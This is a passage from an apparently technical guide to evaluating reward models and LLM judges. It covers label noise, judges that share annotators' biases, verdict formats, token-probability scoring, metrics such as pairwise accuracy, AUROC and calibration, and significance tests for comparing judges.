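If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect judge scores 95%, a judge with a true accuracy of 95% scores 90.5%, and one with a true accuracy of 90% scores 86%. The gap between the last two shrinks from 5 points to 4.5, because a label error rate of $e$ multiplies every difference in accuracy by $1-2e$. The judges keep the same order, but telling them apart takes more items.

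A builder who knows *e*, the share of votes that are wrong, can calculate a judge's true accuracy from its measured accuracy: $a = (m-e)/(1-2e)$. A vote is wrong if most people would have chosen the other reply. PPE's best measured score, 68.6%, corresponds to a true accuracy of 81% if 20% of the votes are wrong, and 96% if 30% are. Nobody has measured *e* for these votes, so the score doesn't show whether the judge is fairly good or nearly perfect.

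The formula does not hold when the judge tends to make the same mistakes as the annotators. Suppose a test has 1,000 items, 50 of them mislabelled, and two judges are equally accurate on the other 950. Judge P's errors are independent of the annotators' errors, while Judge Q shares the annotators' biases, such as a preference for long answers, and repeats all 50 of their mistakes.

| | Judge P | Judge Q |
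|---|---|---|
| Right on the 950 well-labelled items | 855 | 855 |
| Right on the 50 mislabelled items | 45 | 0 |
| **True accuracy** | **90.0%** | **85.5%** |
| Matches with the stored labels | 860 | 905 |
| **Measured accuracy** | **86.0%** | **90.5%** |

Judge Q scores 4.5 points higher in measured accuracy, although its true accuracy is 4.5 points lower. An independent judge would need 95% true accuracy to get the same score. In general, if a judge repeats the annotators' mistake on a share *s* of the mislabelled items, its measured accuracy exceeds its true accuracy by $e(2s-1)$, which is positive when *s* is more than half.

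A reward model can easily share the gold labels' mistakes when its training labels come from the same people or the same model as the gold labels, as they may with RMB's GPT-4 labels. The remedy is to have someone else relabel a random sample of items by a more careful method, without seeing the stored labels. Checking only the items that the reward model got "wrong" would miss every shared mistake, since those count as right.

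### What to do with contested items

A majority vote is the easiest way to settle a disagreement, but it gives a 3–2 split and a 5–0 result the same label. Discussion is slower but can be better, since one annotator may have noticed an error that the others missed. Agreement reached through discussion is no longer independent evidence, however, so each annotator should record a verdict first. Some projects bring in a reviewer instead. OSReward, which covers recordings of computer use, has three annotators and a senior review, while RoboRewardBench, which covers robots, relies on a single reviewer's check.

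A builder can also keep the full distribution of votes. If seven people in ten prefer response A, a judge that gives A a 70% chance of winning matches the votes more closely than one that gives it 99%. Pairwise accuracy gives both judges the same score, so the builder would need a metric that compares predicted probabilities with vote shares.

Benchmarks commonly discard contested items, which makes both expert agreement and judge accuracy look higher than they would be on the full task. In ProcessBench, the first three experts agreed on about 66% of the solutions that were kept. If nearly all of the 30% that were discarded were dropped for lack of agreement, the first three experts agreed on only about 46% of everything they marked. Judges' scores are inflated in the same way. A judge that is right on 90% of the clear items and would be right on 60% of the contested ones scores 90% on the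 published test, but would score 81% if the contested 30% were included.

PPE has a milder version of the problem. Because it leaves out ties, its accuracy figure doesn't measure whether a judge recognizes when two replies are equally good.

Discarding items is sometimes justified. Tan and colleagues examined the responses on which their two checkers disagreed and confirmed that formatting was the cause, so dropping those responses removed faulty labels. There is less reason to drop hard proofs on which experts disagree, because a deployed judge will have to score such proofs too. Builders who drop them should report how many they dropped and publish them separately.

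### When people rightly differ

All of these methods assume that one answer is best for everybody. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests cases where the better answer depends on who is asking. Its questions come from LaMP-QA, a dataset that includes each user's earlier questions and a list of points the user wanted an answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each question, one that covered those points and one that deliberately avoided them. The first is labelled better. The test has 2,830 pairs: 767 on arts and entertainment, 989 on lifestyle and personal development, and 1,074 on society and culture.

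Five annotators divided up the answers and rated them from 1 to 5, so the ratings can't be used to measure agreement between them. They sent 156 pairs back for rewriting in a first round and 26 in a second, and a final checker then approved everything. The preferred answers averaged 4.84 to 4.93 on covering the user's points, and the rejected ones averaged 1.44 to 1.49.

The rejected answers scored 0.27 to 0.67 points lower than the chosen ones on factuality, relevance and helpfulness, so the ratings don't quite support Ma and colleagues' conclusion that the two answers differ only in how well they suit the user. The largest gap was for helpfulness on society and culture, where the averages were 4.97 and 4.30. A judge that ignored the user could detect some of these differences.

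In the main experiment, judges saw nothing about the user. Ma and colleagues withheld the user's history because ordinary reward models are not trained to use it.

| Judge | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3% | 70.7% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 70.9% | 66.8% |
| InternLM2-7B reward model | 66.0% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
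| InternLM2-20B reward model | 63.2% | 67.3% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, given the user's points | 97.8% | 99.1% | 98.6% |

The last row shows that the labels are consistent and that the task is easy for a judge that has information about what the user wants. The other rows are harder to interpret because a judge with no information about the user can only apply general standards, which sometimes match the user's wishes. In the paper's example, the user wanted advice on communicating with a supervisor, and the preferred answer suggested a structured conversation, which is sensible advice for almost anyone. A score of 76% therefore mostly measures how often general standards are enough to pick the preferred answer, and is weak evidence of a judge's ability to adapt to a person.

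Style may account for part of it too. Ma and colleagues trained simple classifiers on features such as sentence length, punctuation and the frequency of words like "the" and "of". These classifiers picked the preferred answer 61% to 65% of the time, and several of the reward models tested score only a few points higher. Ma and colleagues nonetheless take the classifiers' accuracy as evidence against a stylistic shortcut. They also found that paraphrasing every answer changed reward models' accuracy by at most 2.1 points.

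Giving judges the user's raw history made them worse. Their performance recovered, and often passed the original level, when a separate model first turned the history into a list of likely wishes. Ma and colleagues also trained reward models for personalization. Adding a profile helped in 12 of 15 comparisons with an 8-billion-parameter base model, but in only 5 with a 3-billion-parameter one. The smaller models often did better overall.

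Finally, Ma and colleagues checked whether scores on the test predict usefulness. Each of six reward models picked the best of 16 answers from a small policy and was also used to train a copy of that policy by reinforcement learning. A larger model then graded the results against the users' points. The rank correlation with the benchmark was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for training. Both correlations are higher than those of two earlier personalized test sets, which ranged from 0.03 to 0.14, but they are weak, and with six models they could easily be due to chance. InternLM2-1.8B ranked last on the benchmark but second in both practical tests. The paper emphasizes a different statistic, NDCG, which reached 0.92 and 0.93. NDCG gives most of its weight to the top of the list, where the same model came first each time.

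### When a model may supply the labels

Human labels are slow to collect, so builders often want a language model to produce them. Calderon and colleagues devised the alternative annotator test to decide whether that is justified. It needs at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 items that they have all labelled, and it runs as follows:

1. Set one annotator aside. For each item, compare how well that person's label and the model's label match the labels of the remaining annotators.
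2. Work out the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the time and money that the model saves. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers.
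4. Repeat this for every annotator, and correct for having run several significance tests.
5. If the model wins against at least half of the annotators, it passes.

Suppose a model and three experts have marked 100 responses. The model matches the second and third experts better than the first expert does on 15 responses, worse on 20 and equally well on 65. The model therefore does at least as well as the first expert on a share of 0.80, and the expert does at least as well as the model on 0.85. With an allowance (ε) of 0.2, the model wins this comparison (*p* < 0.01), although it is worse more often than it is better. With an allowance of 0.1, it doesn't win (*p* ≈ 0.2). The choice of ε can also decide the result in real data. The models that Calderon and colleagues examined passed on nearly every dataset when ε was above 0.3 and failed on nearly every one when it was below 0.05. Anyone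 using the test should fix ε before seeing the results.

In the original study, six models labelled ten datasets. With simple prompts, none passed on MT-Bench, the dataset most like a reward-model test, even though GPT-4o matched the experts' majority verdict 68% of the time. A model can also fail because there are too few items, so this result doesn't prove that the models were worse than the experts.

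The test requires the same people to label every item, which rules out most crowd data. Omar and colleagues removed this requirement in November 2026. Their version repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and measures how Krippendorff's alpha changes. The model passes if the data show that swapping in its labels increases disagreement by less than 10%. For MultiPref, where human alpha is 0.28, alpha could fall to about 0.21 after the swap and the model would still pass.

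Across 20 datasets and 18 models, 71 of 201 combinations passed when the models reasoned step by step, and 95 passed when each model used its best prompt. The second figure is somewhat inflated, because choosing the best of several prompts on the same data gives a model extra chances to pass. Results depended heavily on the task, with every model passing on the sentiment of restaurant reviews and none passing on persuasiveness.

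One dataset, the everyday photographs, has independent correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could use it to check whether the test favours accurate models. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 less accurate ones. This is encouraging, but people were right about these photographs 94% of the time, and tasks that most annotators get wrong would be harder for the test.

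On such tasks, the test can't help, because it rewards agreement with the annotators. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal model for categorical labels always gives the majority's answer, even when the majority is wrong. Weak annotators are also easier to match. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that labelled at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, so they recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Most of the preference datasets they examined have an alpha below 0.2.

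A model can also pass overall while disagreeing with a smaller group of annotators. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when Omar and colleagues pooled all the annotators. When they ran the test separately for 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx annotators.

Even a model that passes is a risky source of gold labels for testing judges from the same family. Those judges are likely to share its mistakes, which would raise their scores, as happened with Judge Q.

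## Running the judge and scoring its verdicts

Once the responses and gold labels are ready, the builder can run each judge. Judges return different kinds of output, so the builder has to convert each kind into a verdict before scoring it.

### Forms of verdict

The builder can use a trained reward model's scalar score directly, since there is no text to parse and exact ties are rare.

A language model without a scoring layer can score a response with a probability. The builder asks the model whether the response is correct, then reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the model's next word. The score is $p_{\text{yes}}/(p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}})$. This works only if the model's provider exposes these probabilities.

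Any chat model can write a rating, such as a number from 1 to 10, which a short program then extracts from the reply. These ratings are coarse, and Malik and colleagues found that chat models often gave several of the four responses to a prompt the same rating. When the correct response tied for first place, they divided one point by the number of tied responses, so a two-way tie earned half a point and a four-way tie earned a quarter. Choosing randomly among the tied responses would earn the same score on average.

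The judge can also choose between two responses or rank several. Both formats force a decision, but the answer may depend on the order of the responses, so the builder should vary it. Malik and colleagues tried separate ratings and a direct choice among four responses, and reported whichever worked better for each chat model.

The format can matter as much as the model. Zhou and Li ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same items in several ways:

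| Format | Pairwise accuracy | Correct response ranked first of four |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 66.8% | 43.8% |
| Ranking all four responses at once | 58.2% | 36.8% |
| Rating each response separately | 43.8% | 20.0% |
| Random scores | 50% | 25% |

The separate ratings did worse than chance, probably because of ties. Under Zhou and Li's formulas, a judge gets credit only when it scores the correct response strictly higher, so a judge that rated every response 7 would get zero. A published score for written ratings is hard to interpret without knowing how ties were scored.

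Zhou and Li also reworded each prompt twice and counted how often a judge put the four responses in the same order all three times. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did so for 34.6% of items with token probabilities but only 1.6% when it ranked all four at once. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, ranked responses with 69.8% pairwise accuracy, almost equal to the best reward model's 70.0%. But it kept the same order across all three wordings for only 16.3% of items, compared with 58.0% for the reward model.

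Some replies contain no verdict. For example, Malik and colleagues note that providers' safety filters may have blocked some of their Safety prompts. The builder should count missing verdicts as errors and report how many there were, since dropping them would raise the score of a judge that fails to answer the hard items.

### Turning rating tokens into a continuous score

Before a judge model writes a rating, it assigns a probability to every possible rating, and writing a single number discards most of this information. Suppose a judge gives one response a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. It would most likely write 4 for both, but the probability-weighted averages are 4.4 and 3.6.

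Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, use these averages as scores, without any extra training. Their method has four steps:

1. Show the judge a task, two attempts at it and one criterion, and ask for a rating of each attempt on a 20-level scale. Letters stand for the levels, so that each level is a single token.
2. At the point where each rating belongs, read the probabilities of the 20 letters.
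3. Multiply each level's value by its probability and add up the results.
4. Repeat this several times for each criterion, and average everything.

As a formula, a single run on one criterion gives an attempt the average rating

$$m = \sum_{\ell=1}^{20} w_\ell\, q_\ell,$$

where $w_\ell$ is the value of level $\ell$ and $q_\ell$ is the probability that the judge gives to its letter. The attempt's final score is the mean of $m$ over all runs and criteria.

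Kwok and colleagues tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash on recorded attempts at Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Pairwise accuracy was 73.1% when the score used only the most likely rating token and 77.5% when it used all 20. Averaging 16 runs instead of one raised accuracy from 74.7% to about 77.5%. They also split correctness into three criteria: whether the attempt met the requirements, whether its output had the right form, and whether the logs showed errors. Each criterion alone gave 75.2% to 76.4%, and the three together gave 78.3%.

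Much of the gain from using all 20 tokens probably comes from breaking ties. Written ratings tied in 26.7% of comparisons after one run and 5.5% after 16, and the paper's accuracy measure gives no credit for ties. Kwok and colleagues also divided the average score gap between good and bad attempts by the gap's standard deviation. Using all 20 tokens raised this ratio only from 0.775 to 0.799. If the gaps were normally distributed, that increase would add about 0.7 percentage points of accuracy, far less than the 4.4 observed.

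One pair of attempts shows the trade-off. Both sped up a slow database query, but only the correct attempt compared its results with the original query's on the real database. Kwok and colleagues judged the pair 100 times with each method.

| Method | Preferred the correct attempt | Tied | Preferred the wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rating, 5 levels | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Continuous score, 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 |
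| Continuous score, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

With half credit for ties, the three methods would score 56, 69 and 77. A system that has to choose an attempt should therefore use the continuous score. But the wrong attempt never got the higher written rating, so written ratings could be useful where a person can review the ties.

The same approach raised accuracy on 500 pairs of robot videos from 70.8% to 87.4% without changing the underlying model. The continuous score in this test was an average of eight runs, so some of the improvement may come from averaging.

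Comparing every pair of attempts takes many runs, since 20 attempts make 190 pairs. To reduce the number, Kwok and colleagues first arrange the attempts in a random ring and compare neighbours. Each attempt appears once in the first position and once in the second, so a preference for either position cancels out on average. They then compare the $k$ leaders with every other attempt. For $N$ attempts this takes $N + k(N-k) + k(k-1)/2$ comparisons, or 74 with 20 attempts and three leaders.

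Using the method to choose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 at each Terminal-Bench task raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%. A perfect judge would have raised it to 92.1%, so the method achieved a little over a third of the possible improvement.

### What to show the judge

A judge that has a reference answer only needs to check whether the response matches it, rather than work out whether the response is right. Two unrelated benchmarks, both called VerifyBench, test judges that have a reference answer.

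*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 reasoning questions, each with one correct and one incorrect response. The questions are divided equally among four answer types: numbers, algebraic expressions, multiple choice and short text. At least two people checked each response. The judge receives the question, a reference answer and one response, and decides whether the response is correct.

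Strong models do well when given the reference. Qwen3-32B scored 95.8% with it, but only 78.9% when Yan and colleagues removed it. Eleven of the twelve models tested this way lost 5.6 to 19.0 points, and the other, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, scored about 44% either way. A high score with references is therefore weak evidence that a model can judge well without them. Four general reward models, which don't use references, picked the correct response in only 62% to 70% of the pairs, although they had scored 88.5% to 93.3% on the original RewardBench.

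Judges that are given a reference answer still make errors, mostly about equivalence. They wrongly reject a list of values in a different order, or an expression that would match the reference after simplification. GPT-4o scored 90.2% on algebraic expressions overall but 78.1% on equations. Math-verify, a rule-based program, had much more trouble with variation in wording, scoring 85.6% on numbers but 51.6% on short text, where guessing would get 50%.

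Yan and colleagues also built a harder set of 1,000 responses on which five strong models had split three to two. The best score was 87.9%, shared by gpt-oss-120b and a specialized model, CompassVerifier-32B. Because 709 of the responses are wrong, a judge that rejected everything would score 70.9%, only slightly below GPT-4o's 72.6%. Math-verify scored higher than GPT-4o, at 76.0%, probably because it rejects whatever it can't match.

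The five models used to select the hard items are at a disadvantage on them, so comparing these models with other judges on this set would be unfair. At most three of the five had given the right verdict on any item, so their average accuracy during selection could not have exceeded 60%. In the published results they average 60.6%.

The *VerifyBench* of Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used 3,989 university-level and competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. QwQ-32B wrote one response to each question, averaging 4,553 tokens, and experts labelled the responses. Every judge received the reference, but Li and colleagues varied whether it saw only the final answer or the whole response, and whether it could write 8 tokens or about 4,000.

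With an 8-token limit and the whole response, the models that reason before answering produced no valid verdicts, presumably because they ran out of tokens. Counting these as wrong verdicts would greatly understate the models' ability. Qwen3-14B, one of these models, reached 91.1% with the longer limit.

Showing a judge the whole response can help it resolve an ambiguous final answer. The specialized model xVerify-9B-C improved from 89.1% to 91.0% under the short limit when it received the whole response. A builder should give every judge the same kind of input, and it should be the kind the judge will receive in actual use.

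Li and colleagues conclude that specialized verifiers tend to reject correct answers in unfamiliar forms, while general models tend to accept incorrect ones. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these two errors.

### Comparing responses to the same prompt

Pairwise accuracy suits judges that choose between responses. For $n$ pairs, each with a better response $y_i^+$ and a worse one $y_i^-$ to prompt $x_i$, it is

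$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[r(x_i,y_i^+) > r(x_i,y_i^-)\right].$$

Here $r$ is the judge's score, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. One-in-four accuracy, RewardBench 2's stricter rule, is the following share of $M$ prompts:

$$\text{one-in-four accuracy} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\left[r(x_i,y_i^+) > \max_{j=1,2,3} r(x_i,y_{ij}^-)\right].$$

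This is the better guide to best-of-N selection, where one overrated response is enough to cause a mistake.

A judge with 90% pairwise accuracy would prefer the correct answer to all three wrong answers on $0.9^3$, or about 73%, of prompts if its errors were independent. The actual score depends on how the errors cluster. Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts with three pairs each, and the judge gets 300 of the 3,000 pairs wrong. If each error falls on a different prompt, the judge fails 300 prompts and scores 70%. If the errors fall three to a prompt, it fails only 100 and scores 90%.

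Some clustering is inevitable because all three comparisons share the correct response's score. Random scores get 50% of pairs right, but they put the correct response first in a set of four 25% of the time, not the 12.5% expected if the comparisons were independent. If the judge's scores had independent bell-curve errors with the same spread, 90% on pairs would correspond to about 78% on sets of four. Differences in difficulty between prompts cause further clustering.

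Neither metric works for a question with several right answers. RewardBench 2's Ties domain asks, for example, for a color of the rainbow. Its score is a weighted combination of two tests. The first asks whether every right answer outscores every wrong one:

$$\min r(\text{right}) > \max r(\text{wrong}).$$

The second asks whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap among the right ones:

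$$\min r(\text{right}) - \max r(\text{wrong}) > \max r(\text{right}) - \min r(\text{right}).$$

Suppose a judge gives "red" 8, "green" 3 and "brown" 2.5. It passes the first test but fails the second, because it scores "red" 5 points above "green" but "green" only half a point above "brown". A policy trained on these scores would have a stronger incentive to answer "red" every time than to avoid wrong answers.

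RewardBench 2's overall score is a plain average of its six domain scores, so each of the 102 Ties prompts counts nearly five times as much as each of the 495 Focus prompts. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average in Malik and colleagues' results, 84.1, but it scored 81.2 on Ties, where two lower-ranked models scored about 90. For choosing a judge for open-ended questions, the domain score is therefore more useful than the average.

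### Marking pass/fail verdicts

A judge that returns pass or fail can make two kinds of error. Success recall is the share of truly successful responses that it passes, and fail recall is the share of truly failed responses that it fails. Balanced accuracy is their mean:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{success recall} + \text{fail recall}}{2}.$$

A judge that gives every response the same verdict has a balanced accuracy of 50%, no matter what proportion of the responses is correct. Its ordinary accuracy depends on that proportion. For example, the physics percentages that Li and colleagues report are consistent with a set in which 876 of 997 responses are correct. If so, a judge that marked every response correct would have an accuracy of 87.9%, slightly higher than the 86.7% that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct achieved.

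In mathematics, their figures fit 362 correct responses out of 999, which makes it possible to work out the fail recalls. These results are for judges that received the whole response and had the longer limit:

| Judge | Accuracy | Success recall | Fail recall | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-8B-I (specialized) | 81.6% | 55.8% | 96.2% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3-14B (general) | 85.4% | 80.1% | 88.4% | 84.2% |
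| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (general) | 72.4% | 78.7% | 68.8% | 73.7% |

The specialized judge rejected almost half of the correct answers, and the DeepSeek model accepted almost a third of the wrong ones. Their balanced accuracies are close, but their mistakes would affect training very differently. Qwen3-14B had a higher balanced accuracy than both, so the contrast between specialized and general judges is only a tendency.

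How far to trust a single "pass" depends on both recalls and on the base rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose a judge has a success recall of 91.1% and a fail recall of 88.9%, as in OSReward's test on recordings of computer use, and it scores two batches of 1,000 attempts.

| | 43% of attempts succeed | 10% of attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Successes that the judge passes | 392 | 91 |
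| Failures that the judge passes | 63 | 100 |
| **Share of passes that are real successes** | **86%** | **48%** |
| Overall accuracy | 89.8% | 89.1% |

The judge and its recalls are the same in both batches, and its overall accuracy barely changes. But when successes are rare, there are many more failures for it to pass by mistake, and more than half of its passes are wrong. With a base rate of $\pi$, success recall $s$ and fail recall $f$, the share of passes that are real successes is

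$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)(1-f)}.$$

To keep this share at 86% when only 10% of attempts succeed, the judge would need about 98.4% fail recall. High fail recall matters most when a weak policy starts training on difficult tasks, because most of its attempts fail. A benchmark balanced between successes and failures will overstate how trustworthy the judge's passes are in that setting. The builder should therefore estimate the policy's success rate and apply the formula.

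### Scores on a common scale

A pass/fail verdict requires a pass mark, and different pass marks give different recalls. AUROC measures how well the scores separate successes from failures without choosing one. It compares each of the $n_+$ successes with each of the $n_-$ failures, including those from different prompts:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+n_-}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+}\sum_{j=1}^{n_-}\left(\mathbf{1}[s_i^+ > s_j^-] + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}[s_i^+ = s_j^-]\right).$$

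$s_i^+$ is the score of a success and $s_j^-$ is the score of a failure. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. For a judge that returns only pass or fail, AUROC equals balanced accuracy.

AUROC can be much lower than pairwise accuracy. On the train question, Judge 2 gave the correct answer 7.5 and the wrong ones 7.1, 6.0 and 7.2. Suppose that on a second question it gives the correct answer 2.1 and the wrong ones 1.5, 1.0 and 0.2. Its pairwise accuracy is 100%, because the correct answer scores highest on both questions. But AUROC compares every correct answer with every wrong one across both questions, and the second correct answer scores below all three wrong answers to the first. The correct answer therefore scores higher in only 9 of the 12 comparisons, and AUROC is 0.75. Anyone who plans to use one pass mark for all prompts should report AUROC. A single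 AUROC figure can still hide a weakness on one kind of failure, which is why some tests of robot judges report it separately for each kind.

When the gold labels are ratings, mean absolute error measures how far the judge's ratings $\hat{y}_i$ are from the gold ratings $y_i$:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\hat{y}_i-y_i|.$$

A lower mean absolute error (MAE) is better, but it should be compared with a baseline. If gold ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 5, a judge that always answers 3 has an MAE of 1.2. MAE also doesn't show the direction of errors, so a judge that always rates one point too high gets the same MAE as one that is equally often a point too high or too low. Kwok and colleagues reduced the MAE of RoboReward-8B, a judge trained on robot videos, from 1.11 to 0.72 by averaging eight continuous ratings.

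Rank correlation ignores the size of the ratings and compares only their order. Spearman's version, when there are no ties, is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between an item's rank in the gold order and its rank in the judge's order. A value of 1 means identical orders and −1 means reversed ones.

Ranking the four train answers by how close they are to the correct time gives A, D, B, C. Judge 2's scores give the same order, so its rank correlation is 1. Judge 1 swaps A and D, so its correlation is still 0.8 even though it ranks a wrong answer first. Rank correlation is useful when the whole order matters, but it is a poor guide when a system will use only the top response.

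Kwok and colleagues tested whether a judge's score rises as a task progresses by correlating the score with the step number. Their method reached a correlation of 0.966 on robot videos. TOPReward, which uses the probability of "true" as its score, reached only 0.565 because that probability tended to jump to 1 almost immediately, leaving no room to rise. However, a judge that only counted steps would get a perfect correlation of 1. On Terminal-Bench, the correlation was 0.848 for successful attempts and still 0.769 for failed ones, so a high correlation is weak evidence that a judge can recognize failure.

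### Calibration

A judge is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Among responses to which it gives an 80% chance of being correct, about 80% should be correct. To measure this, the builder sorts the predictions into $B$ bins by probability and compares each bin's average prediction with the share that turned out to be correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

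$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{n}\left|\text{observed share}_b - \text{average prediction}_b\right|.$$

A Bradley-Terry reward model returns scores, so the builder first has to convert them. The probability that response $i$ is the best of four is

$$P_i = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4}e^{r_j}}.$$

On the train question, Judge 1 gives correct answer A a 35% chance of being the best and wrong answer D a 58% chance. Judge 2 gives A 38% and D 28%.

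Calibration and accuracy measure different things. Doubling all of Judge 2's scores would raise A's probability to 49% without changing the ranking. A developer can therefore often improve calibration without affecting accuracy by fitting a single multiplier on separate data. A judge that gave every response a 25% chance would have an ECE of zero on sets where one answer in four is correct, but it would be useless for choosing between the answers.

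*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) measured the calibration of Bradley-Terry models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, leaving out the Ties domain, and found that better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. The relationship was strong but imperfect, so some models rank well on one measure and less well on the other.

The link with accuracy was strongest for Focus and Safety and weakest for Math and Precise Instruction Following. Thies and colleagues suggest that correctness is more gradual in Focus and Safety, which lets confidence track quality, while in mathematics or rule-following a small slip can make the whole response wrong. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. They also leave the effect of calibration on training to future work.

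The published formula for converting scores to probabilities divides each score by the sum of the four scores, without exponentiating them first. Raw Bradley-Terry scores can be negative, so the formula makes sense only if the scores have already been exponentiated. Anyone repeating the measurement should check whether they were, because exponentiating changes every probability.

The probabilities always add up to 1 across the four responses, even if all four are correct or all four are wrong. A judge with a low calibration error on RewardBench 2 can therefore estimate which response is correct when exactly one is. But a developer who wants the probability that a single response is correct has to measure calibration on individually labelled responses.

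## Telling whether one judge is better than another

Suppose two judges give pass/fail verdicts on the same 1,019 items. Judge X matches the gold label on 914 (89.7%) and Judge Y on 912 (89.5%). A different set of equally good items could easily have put Judge Y ahead, even though a leaderboard based on these items would rank Judge X first.

The standard error estimates how much a score would vary from one such set to another. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it for a score $p$ on $n$ independent items as

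$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Judge X's standard error is 0.95 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.9 points, either way, so Judge X's runs from 87.8% to 91.6%. Judge Y's runs from 87.6% to 91.4%.

### Counting disagreements

Items that both judges get right, or both get wrong, don't help to show which judge is better. McNemar's test uses only the items on which one judge is right and the other wrong. With invented counts, the 1,019 items might divide like this:

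| | Judge Y right | Judge Y wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge X right** | 880 | 34 |
| **Judge X wrong** | 32 | 73 |

If the judges were equally accurate, each of the 66 disagreements would be as likely to favour one as the other. With $b$ and $c$ as the two disagreement counts, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(|34-32|-1)^2}{66} = 0.015,$$

which gives a *p*-value of 0.90. A split at least this uneven would be very common between equally accurate judges. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), which compares detectors of AI-written text, uses this formula for 25 or more disagreements and an exact binomial calculation for fewer.

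Pairing matters more when the gap is larger. Suppose Judge Z gets 894 items right (87.7%), 20 fewer than Judge X. Their separate confidence intervals overlap, and a test that ignored the pairing would find no significant difference. But if they disagree on only 66 items, with Judge X right on 43 and Judge Z on 23, McNemar's test gives *p* = 0.02. If they disagree on 200, split 110 to 90, the gap is still 20 items but *p* rises to 0.18. Pairing removes the variation from some items being easy or hard for both judges, so it helps most when the judges usually succeed and fail on the same items.

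Published tables rarely include the disagreement counts. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared many pairs of language models and found that the standard error of the paired difference is usually close to the standard error of one model's score. Here, that rule of thumb gives 0.95 points, compared with 0.80 from the invented counts. Wang studied models answering questions, so the rule may fit judges less well, but it suggests being suspicious of gaps under about 2 points on a test of this size.

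A builder can also work out the necessary number of items in advance. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap $\delta$ at the 5% level, between judges that disagree on a share $d$ of items, Miller's sample-size formula reduces to roughly

$$n = \frac{7.85\,d}{\delta^2}.$$

When two judges disagree on 6.5% of items, detecting a 2-point gap between them takes about 1,300 items. Detecting the 0.2-point gap between Judge X and Judge Y would take about 130,000, which would hardly be worth the effort.

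A non-significant result doesn't show that two judges are equally good. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which tests ways to reduce judges' biases on 400 items, describes such results as "no evidence of effect" at that sample size. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) usefully separates equivalence from uncertainty. It calls two judges "separated" if the 95% interval for their accuracy difference excludes zero, at "parity" if the 90% interval lies within 5 points of zero, and otherwise "inconclusive". Judge X and Judge Y would be at parity under this rule, but a 1-point margin would make the result inconclusive. The paper's margin was chosen after the fact, and a builder should choose one beforehand.

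### Items that share a prompt

The calculations so far treat items as independent. They often aren't: RM-Bench makes nine comparisons from each prompt, and a judge that misunderstands the prompt may get all nine wrong. If each prompt contributes $m$ items and the judge's results on them have correlation $\rho$, the standard error grows by a factor of about

$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With four items per prompt and a correlation of 0.3 between items from the same prompt, the standard error is 38% larger than if the items were independent. With perfect correlation it doubles, because the test then contains only as many independent observations as prompts. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error.

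In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-point checklists. The model was wrong on 4.7% of 1,800 verdicts. Zhu's interval for this error rate is 2.6% to 6.9%, which allows for the verdicts coming from only 13 questions. Treating the verdicts as independent would give a narrower interval of about 3.7% to 5.7%.

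To compare two judges on grouped items, a builder can draw prompts at random with replacement, keeping each prompt's items together, and calculate the gap between the judges. Repeating this 10,000 times and taking the middle 95% of the gaps gives an interval that accounts for both the pairing and the grouping. The Python library *evalci* (2026) includes paired and clustered comparisons of this kind.

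### Averages over small subsets

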